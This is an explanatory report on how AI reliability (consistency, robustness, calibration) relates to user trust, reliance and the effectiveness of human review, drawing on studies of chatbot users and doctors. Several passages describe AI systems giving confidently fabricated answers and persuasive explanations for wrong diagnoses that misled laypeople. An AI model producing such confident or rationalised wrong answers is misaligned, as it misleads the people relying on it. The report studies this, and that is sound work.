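# How AI reliability affects user trust and human oversight

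## What reliability, trust, reliance and oversight mean, and how they combine

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Most commonly, a person reads an output and decides whether to accept it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which this fails. A maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that a newer version has replaced, and the language model presents the old procedure as current. A technician accepts it and takes the wrong action, although no single component appears to have broken. The error is silent, meaning that nothing in the output shows it is wrong.

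Reliability is how often the assistant errs, and in what ways. Trust is what the technician thought of the assistant, and the technician relied on it by following the procedure. Oversight was effective if the technician's presence made the work better than the assistant would have made it alone. People use these words loosely, and a lot of confusion about keeping a "human in the loop" comes from taking evidence about one of them as evidence about another.

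### Reliability

Engineers call a system reliable if it dependably performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, and if there is evidence to prove it. Pan and colleagues apply roughly this definition to AI. Average accuracy on a test measures only part of reliability in this sense.

Two AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps) can both be right 90% of the time but differ in how predictably they fail. A steady agent always succeeds on the same 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task. A benchmark that runs each task once gives them the same score. If it runs each task five times, the steady agent gets all five right on 90% of tasks, but the erratic agent does so on only about 59% (0.9⁵). A supervisor can learn which tasks the steady agent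 fails and keep it away from them, but can't do this with the erratic agent because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control approach reliability. From this they drew four dimensions of reliability, which they measure with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², which equals 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. For example, an airline agent that grants a refund on three of five identical requests scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score by design, so that the measure does not simply repeat accuracy.

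Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The metric divides accuracy under altered conditions by ordinary accuracy and caps the result at 1. These conditions include tool failures, reordered data fields and rewordings that keep the meaning, such as "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence tracks its success. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent is well calibrated if the outputs it rates at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that is right on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer choose which outputs to check.

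Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how much damage an agent's failures do. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a constraint and the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep it out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that need web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, injected tool faults and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. Over those 24 months accuracy climbed, but overall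 reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Among the dimensions of reliability, calibration and safety improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, perhaps because a larger model has more routes to a solution.

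On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same group maintains, an agent with 27.6% accuracy and another with 46.7% both have an overall reliability of 0.76, so agents can differ in accuracy without differing in overall reliability. It is harder to say whether one measure has risen "more slowly" than the other, because accuracy is a share of tasks, the reliability score is an average of several indices, and the two have no common unit. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the earlier preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the choice of metrics is partly subjective and that a straight line through their preprint data would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect, but have not shown, that each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before. The preprint's consistency formula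 also wrongly gave a zero to every task with mixed outcomes. The final version corrects this, adds newer models and reaches the same conclusion.

Later evaluations find the same lack of consistency. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, the share of tasks that agents solve at least once in five attempts is about 31 points higher than the share they solve all five times. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once over repeated runs but only 12 of them every time. These results are snapshots, so they show the size of the gap but not whether it is changing. Training might narrow it. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a Qwen model's estimated rate of repeated success rose after reinforcement fine-tuning, while the range of tasks it could solve given many tries stayed about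 the same.

A system that is never wrong is automatically consistent, so with perfect accuracy there would be no need to consider consistency separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but deny that current agents are near that point. For high-stakes autonomous work, the blog post puts the necessary accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999%. Below that level, they treat inconsistency as less serious where a person approves the output before it takes effect, because the person can reject a bad suggestion, which makes it annoying rather than dangerous. This is reasonable for coding assistants, but it assumes that the person does reject the bad suggestions.

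### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines predates current AI systems. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It defines reliance as behaviour, and links the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit.

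Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand. People sometimes have to use a system they don't much trust. Trust therefore influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so a questionnaire in which staff report high trust in a tool is weak evidence of what they do with its output.

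Lee and See want trust to be calibrated, so that it rises and falls with what the system can do. Their examples of too much trust are the pilots who did not take control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of too little trust is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

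Trust has poor resolution when a large change in a system's capability produces only a small change in trust. It has poor specificity when a person trusts a system as a whole and does not distinguish the functions it performs well from the ones it performs badly. Both faults are more likely when an AI system has weak robustness, because the user forms an opinion of it under ordinary conditions and keeps that opinion when a reworded question or an unusual file makes it perform worse without an obvious sign.

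### Accepting and rejecting output

When a person reviews an output there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Counting how often people agree with the system mixes successful reliance with failed reliance, because it adds together the two cells on the left, accepting right outputs and accepting wrong ones. In a simplified example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong output always yields the right answer, and rejecting a right output always yields a wrong one.

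| Reviewer | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected | Agreement with system | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% |
| Discriminates fairly well | 18 | 60 | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Rejects only right outputs | 78 | 0 | 92.2% | 82.2% |

How often a reviewer agrees with the system doesn't show how well they rely on it. Two of these reviewers agree with the system equally often, but their accuracy differs by 12 points, and the reviewer who agrees most often contributes nothing. Counting how often people switch to the system's answer has the same defect, because they can switch to wrong answers.

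Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Even among these, eight reported the rate of agreement and eight the rate of switching, alongside better measures. They also discuss the problem that a person might have given the same answer without the advice, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the system influenced them. To address this, Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed recording the person's own answer first, then looking only at cases where the advice conflicts with it. These cases show whether people who start out wrong switch to the right advice, and whether people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

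This is a clear improvement, and 20 of the 22 studies collected a first answer in at least some of their experiments. But making people commit to a judgement before they see the system's is also a known remedy for over-reliance, called cognitive forcing. Collecting a first answer may therefore improve people's reliance on the system as well as measure it, and people could well do worse in a workplace where the output appears first. Most of the participants were also novices (in 20 of the 22 studies), so the results do not necessarily apply to doctors or judges.

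Three terms describe how people rely on a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, so the person may never look at the evidence. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, often after seeing the algorithm err, even when the algorithm performs better. Automation bias and complacency lead people to miss wrong outputs, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct ones.

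### When review improves on the system alone

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention by people to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The paper judges oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so having a reviewer present is not enough. It also warns that a badly designed arrangement can leave a person responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it.

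Success also needs a standard of comparison, and there are at least two. One requires the human and the system together to beat the system alone, and the other requires them only to do no worse than the human alone. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, a person working without it 80%, and the two together 85%. Adding the person lowers accuracy by five percentage points for an organisation that would otherwise let the system run unattended, while adding the system raises it by five points for one that would otherwise have used only the person. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only when the combination beats both the human alone and the system alone. They treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight, above taking over when the system fails and above detecting its errors.

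The comparison with the system alone comes down to a short piece of arithmetic. Let p be the error rate, the share of the system's outputs that are wrong before review. Let q be the catch rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. Let f be the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. A final answer can then be right in two ways. Either the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens in a share (1 − p)(1 − f) of cases, or the system was wrong and the reviewer put it right, which happens in a share pq. So

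final accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − f) + pq.

The system alone has an accuracy of 1 − p. Subtract that, and the change that review makes is pq − (1 − p)f. Review helps only if

pq > (1 − p)f,

that is, if the reviewer repairs more outputs than he or she spoils. The table works this out for two systems, with f = 0.02 in both. The inputs are illustrative and come from no study.

| Per 10,000 outputs | p = 0.10, q = 0.6 | p = 0.01, q = 0.2 |
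|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught and corrected | 600 | 20 |
| System errors that survive | 400 | 80 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 180 | 198 |
| Accuracy before review | 90% | 99% |
| Accuracy after review | 94.2% | 97.2% |

Review adds 4.2 points to the weaker system's accuracy but takes about 1.8 from the stronger one's, mainly because the reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs. Even a reviewer who caught every error of the 99% system would lower its accuracy to about 98%, by fixing 100 errors but overriding 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Solving the condition for p shows that review improves accuracy only when the system's error rate is above f/(q + f). That threshold is about 3.2% at a catch rate of 0.6 and about 9.1% at 0.2. If the reviewer of the 99% system still catches only one error in five, review breaks even when false overrides fall to about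 one in 500 correct outputs.

The catch rate falls by two thirds between the columns, but the system errors that get past the reviewer also fall, from 4% of all outputs to 0.8%. Reviewers can therefore become less vigilant even as fewer bad outputs reach anyone. An organisation could also cite the 0.8% as proof that its review works, even though nearly all of the improvement came from the system and the reviewers made the final answers worse.

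Some models of human review avoid the difficulty by assuming that reviewers are always correct. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does this explicitly, for simplicity, which amounts to setting q = 1 and f = 0. Under that assumption, review can never do harm, and the only remaining questions are how much of it to use and where.

The formula counts all errors alike and leaves out reviewers' time. If missing an error does much more harm than wrongly changing a correct output, review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy. For the 99% system, the harm would have to be about ten times as great, which is plausible when the error is a missed tumour and the false override is an unnecessary second scan. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets up a task in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so checking everything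 saves time only when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The AI reviewer in its experiment mostly checked everything or nothing and switched near that point, though this isn't evidence of how people behave.

More seriously, p, q and f are probably not independent. A suspicious reviewer tends to catch more errors but also to spoil more good outputs, so telling reviewers to be more critical can raise both q and f. A fall in p may also lower q, if people stop looking hard for rare errors. Experiments on reviewers' attention and pay can test this.

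The other dimensions of reliability also matter here. Consistent failures are easier to learn, which should raise q. Weak robustness means that p can jump without warning. Discrimination may matter most, because it allows selective review. Suppose the 99% system flags a tenth of its outputs as doubtful, and 70 of its 100 errors per 10,000 outputs fall in that tenth. A reviewer who checked only the flagged outputs, with a catch rate of 0.6 and the same 2% rate of false overrides, would correct 42 errors and spoil about 19 good outputs, raising accuracy to about 99.2%. If the same reviewer checked every output, accuracy would fall to 97.6%. But selective review needs a system whose confidence separates its failures from its successes, and Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement in that ability on GAIA.

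## Members of the public using chatbots that answer wrongly

People ask chatbots about moles, tax forms and old films mostly because they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a wrong one. Checking the answer elsewhere would use up most of the time the chatbot saved them. They usually judge an answer by how it looks and whether earlier answers turned out to be right.

Fluency and confidence are sensible cues for judging advice from a person. Somebody who explains a diagnosis fluently has usually studied medicine, and somebody who doesn't know tends to hesitate. A language model can write equally smooth prose whether it is right or wrong, so these cues are less useful for judging a chatbot's answers.

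### How people judge an answer they can't check

Fluent text can convince people even when it has little content. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that laypeople in a study of skin diagnosis found a language model's explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This may be because a vague explanation contains few claims that a reader could recognise as false. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

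Quotations and a confident tone also mislead people who know a subject well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran live trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. The players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, but coherent reasoning and a grasp of what the question asked were better signs of a right answer. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ. Agreement also swayed the players. When a team started with a wrong answer and one of its two agents gave the same one, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time.

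People remember their past experience with a system poorly, so it is an unreliable guide to the system's accuracy. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had participants review the output of simulated systems whose accuracy never changed. Participants thought a system that located objects in images got worse over time and one that sorted texts by topic got better. In the image task, people who corrected the system's mistakes by hand rated it as less accurate than did people who only marked each output right or wrong, perhaps because correcting an error makes it more memorable.

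Participants in those experiments looked for errors, but a chatbot user may never learn that an answer was wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong and the user finds out about a quarter of these. The user then knows of errors in 5% of answers, and if they assume the rest are correct, they will think the chatbot is right 95% of the time.

### Questions chosen because the model gets them wrong

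When an AI system is usually right, it is hard to tell blind acceptance from sensible delegation. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to separate the two with six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in text on the internet, so a model trained on that text tends to make them up. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 people, only some participants had access to its answers. Everyone could decline to answer a question.

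In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people with access to it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a second experiment used recorded answers. In that experiment, people without AI declined 44% and people with access declined 3%. Three further experiments paid half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer. These participants lost 10 cents for each wrong answer and got nothing for declining.

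| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| With payment reminders | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| With AI answers shown automatically | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
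| | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

The paper's overall fall in accuracy, from 27.5% to 9.2%, combines the three rows without payment. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. Unpaid participants without AI were well calibrated, rating their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and getting 28% of the questions right. Those with AI were more confident but less accurate, rating their confidence at 76 and getting 10% right.

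Many participants seem to have copied the answers they were shown. In these later experiments, participants saw one of three recorded answers to each question. Marcoccia and colleagues describe all 18 recorded answers as incorrect, but their answer key accepts one (a green turtle) and arguably a second (a white football kit). People who copied every answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11%, and the unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 10.5%.

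Having money at stake made people consult the AI less when they had the choice, and get more answers right. But they still answered far more often than was justified, since answering made money on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. In the experiment with payment reminders, the rates in the table imply an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it, whereas declining all six would have lost nothing.

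The choice of questions supports a fairly strong conclusion that having an answer available, even a bad one, makes people much less willing to say "I don't know". How often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use can't be inferred from these questions. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one (which vehicle a character drives) but were often right on the others.

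The participants were also not as clearly unreasonable as the paper implies. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring can't have been sensible delegation, because the tool was unreliable. But the participants didn't know this, and got no feedback that would have shown them. Someone whose usual chatbot does well on film questions has some reason to believe this one. The researchers accept that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same degree when the advice is usually right. With advice like that, answering more questions would mostly be an improvement.

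Capraro told IBM Think that people normally move only part of the way towards a human adviser's opinion, whereas the behaviour in the experiments looked more like outsourcing the judgement altogether. He may be right, but the experiments had no condition in which a person gave the same wrong answers, so they can't show how much of the effect is due to AI and how much to having any answer on the screen.

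### Advice that is sometimes right

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale each time.

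The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when it gave right answers and 31.5% when it gave wrong ones. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning.

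The 80% figure probably overstates how far people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the most tempting one, so some of the people who gave it would have done so without the chatbot. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because it compares people who got the bad advice with people who didn't.

Access to the chatbot also raised accuracy on average, from the 45.8% that people managed alone to 51% (the average of the two AI figures), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would have raised accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. These problems are unusually favourable to AI because most people get them wrong unaided, while the film questions were unusually unfavourable because nearly all the advice was bad.

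Shaw and Nave then tried to change people's behaviour. A limit of 30 seconds per problem lowered accuracy, but participants still did much better with right advice than with wrong advice. In another experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and received feedback after each problem. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. This was still well below the 64% they scored on the single problem that each of them solved without the chatbot. Since the experiment combined money with feedback, it can't separate their effects.

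The text around a chatbot's answer also matters. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) studied 623 laypeople and 153 primary care doctors. The laypeople judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI prediction that was right on 10 of them. Some saw only the prediction and a confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image, a set of similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

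| What laypeople saw with the prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations led to the largest gain and the largest loss. A separate model made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V gave reasons for it whether it was right or wrong. In one case the model diagnosed an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match, which looks like evidence to a layperson. Xu, the lead author, similarly says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices may be persuaded by the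 explanation itself. The doctors, who had a different and harder task, mostly resisted wrong explanations.

Laypeople's accuracy still rose more with written explanations than with a bare prediction (7.7 points against 4.8), because the AI was right 83% of the time. Compared with the bare prediction, the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. On those figures, adding an explanation raises average accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This calculation counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Someone who cares more about missing a cancer would want a more accurate AI before adding persuasive explanations.

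Both laypeople and doctors also did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before forming their own view. This supports cognitive forcing, but a chatbot user who has no idea what the answer is may have no initial view to commit to.

### Turning away from an algorithm that errs

In older research, people did the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, often their own. The forecasts covered questions such as how well business-school applicants would go on to do. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model performed, some saw how the human performed, some saw both and some saw neither. Those who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

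Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants made a numerical estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise the estimate. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. This preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did.

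The two sets of results are compatible, because the participants knew different things. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, so they relied on their expectations of algorithms in general. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen their algorithm make mistakes. The alternative to the algorithm also differed, and people often trust their own judgement more than a stranger's. Chatbot users are usually closer to Logg and colleagues' participants. They seldom see a scored record of the chatbot's answers, and they consult it on questions where they have little confidence in themselves. This would explain why the film and reasoning experiments found so much acceptance.

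People who see errors don't necessarily turn against the whole system. Participants who got feedback in Shaw and Nave's study rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. This is closer to calibrated trust than to aversion, though the payment may have helped.

The kind of error people see could also matter. Generative AI sometimes fails at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard, and failing at an easy task might look like a sign of deeper incompetence. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool make ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures came on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex ones for others.

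Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The experimenters picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and got to use the tool. Under this rule people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so a bid measures how much they rely on the tool when money is at stake.

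More errors lowered the bids, from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study had the power to detect a gap of about 5 cents, so a smaller effect could still exist. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work that found people judge a model to be less accurate when it fails at something easy. Their own participants also lowered their stated expectations of AI more after easy failures, though their bids didn't clearly differ.

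The bids also changed surprisingly little with the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just watched, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, a weak response to reliability that Lee and See would call poor resolution. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about doing so could explain why the bids were low. But if those doubts lowered every bid by the same proportion, a bid of 27 cents after one failure should have become about 15 cents after five.

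### Having the model state its uncertainty

If people take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, a chatbot could help them by sounding less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seemed to improve because they relied less on the engine's wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

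So wording does change reliance, but whether the change helps depends on which answers the chatbot expresses doubt about. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 200 answers. The table uses illustrative figures to compare doubts that fall mostly on wrong answers with doubts that fall at random.

| | Doubts mostly on wrong answers | Doubts at random |
|---|---|---|
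| Wrong answers among the 200 doubtful ones | 120 | 40 |
| Right answers among the 200 doubtful ones | 80 | 160 |
| Error rate among the 800 confident answers | 10% | 20% |

A user who ignores every doubtful answer in the second column rejects 160 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. The 800 answers without a warning are no safer than before, but the user may well trust them more, having learned that the chatbot gives a warning when it is unsure. Badly placed warnings can therefore make the same person rely too little on some answers and too much on others.

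Confidence percentages have the same weakness. In the trivia tournaments, each agent gave a confidence score with its answer. Gor and colleagues found that when the human players and an AI agent disagreed, using the agent's confidence to decide who was right was little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another gave the correct answer, nitrogen, with 87% confidence.

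Users need a confidence score when they disagree with the AI, not on easy questions where they agree. A system can therefore look well calibrated across all questions while its confidence scores are almost useless to the user on the contested ones. Different developers had also built the 16 agents from different models, mostly older than today's, so a score of 90% from one agent wasn't equivalent to 90% from another. People who switch between chatbots can't compare confidence scores directly either.

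Explanations helped more when they gave people something to check. Trivia players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, which they could compare with what they already knew. Written reasons misled laypeople in the dermatology study, but most people can't make that kind of comparison with a photograph of a mole.

### Why use can rise while trust falls

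A poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, found that one in three people use AI for physical or mental health advice, DHInsights reports. Heavier users were more likely to trust the output, but this doesn't show which comes first. People who trust a chatbot may use it more, or frequent use may build trust, especially if most errors go unnoticed.

Surveys of software developers have found use and trust moving in opposite directions over time. This can happen even if people who use AI more also trust it more at any one moment. One reason is that the group of users changes. Suppose 30 people in 100 use chatbots this year and rate their trust at 7 out of 10. Next year another 30 start, because a chatbot now comes with their phone, and they rate their trust at 4. Use has doubled and average trust among users has fallen to 5.5, although nobody has changed their mind. Heavier users could still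 trust chatbots more than lighter users do in both years.

People can lose trust in a chatbot and still use it, since reliance doesn't depend on trust alone. Asking takes seconds, and a wrong answer does little harm when the request is for a recipe or a first draft, so even a chatbot that is often wrong can be worth asking. Some people may trust it less because they have started to check its answers, in which case their lower trust accompanies safer use.

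People also don't always choose to consult AI. Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and a survey may count everyone who reads one as a user. In the film experiment that displayed the AI's answers automatically, unpaid participants declined only 1% of the questions and got 7% right, slightly worse than when they had to ask for the advice. People who say in a survey that they distrust AI may still act on AI answers they didn't request.

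## Doctors given unreliable diagnostic advice

Doctors usually know more about the questions they ask an AI system than chatbot users know about theirs, and they can often examine the evidence themselves. If a system labels a heart sound as normal, a doctor can listen to it and disagree. Hospitals depend on this when they let a system suggest a diagnosis but leave the decision to a doctor. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that it is not always safe to assume that the reviewers in such arrangements are effective and consistent.

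A doctor's ability to disagree with a diagnostic system matters most when the system becomes less accurate than it used to be. A software fault or a change in the mix of patients can cause this, and the doctor may be the first person with a chance to notice.

### Forty heart sounds and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind. They asked 48 German-speaking participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (licensed doctors still under supervision) and only 11 were experienced doctors.

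The instructions told participants the system had been 96% accurate in validation, flagging 97% of abnormal recordings and clearing 89% of normal ones. In fact the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand to produce the errors they wanted. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, always in the same order, each with five normal and five abnormal sounds. The system was right on nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, to give participants a further sign that something was wrong.

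Half the participants saw the system's recommendation before they classified a sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone rated their confidence in each classification and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the system. They received no feedback on whether their classifications were correct.

Accuracy with the system's help fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. By the end, the system had been wrong ten times in a row, but only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards without prompting that it had got worse. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said it had become less reliable.

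Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so rejecting a recommendation always gave the correct answer. The participants caught 58.3% of the errors, whereas tossing a coin would have caught about 50%.

Participants also introduced errors while the system was working well. To finish the first block at 81.5% accuracy, they must have overridden between about 10% of the system's correct recommendations, if they caught none of its errors, and 21%, if they caught them all. Both figures are far above the 2% rate of false overrides in the earlier worked examples, though listening for a faint murmur through headphones is hard.

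### Oversight block by block

Schlicker and colleagues propose the same two standards of success as before: doing better than the system alone and doing no worse than people alone. Whether the results meet these standards depends on the block.

| Block | System alone | People with the system | Better than the system alone? | At least as good as people alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% | No | Apparently yes |
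| 2 | 60% | Above 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% | Yes | No |

The word "apparently" is there because the paper reports accuracy below the unassisted level only from the second block onwards. The last column is less certain than the one before it because the unassisted figures come from the 24 people who classified first, and the main analysis doesn't test the gap between those figures and the assisted ones.

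No block clearly meets both standards. While the system worked, the participants using it did worse than the system alone, and once it began to fail, they did worse than they would have without it. The "yes" in the last row also means very little, since any effort at all does better than a system that is always wrong.

A hospital that has doctors review a system's diagnoses as a safeguard accepts some loss of accuracy in ordinary times in return for protection during a failure. In the experiment, review lowered accuracy by 8.5 points when the system was 90% accurate and raised it by 58.3 points when the system had failed completely. If these were the only two states, review would raise average accuracy only if the system spent more than about 13% of its time in total failure. No hospital would knowingly tolerate that for long. This rough comparison treats all mistakes as equally harmful.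 It also leaves out the possibility that a doctor who noticed the failure could switch the system off and save many later patients, although most participants didn't notice.

### Doubting oneself before doubting the system

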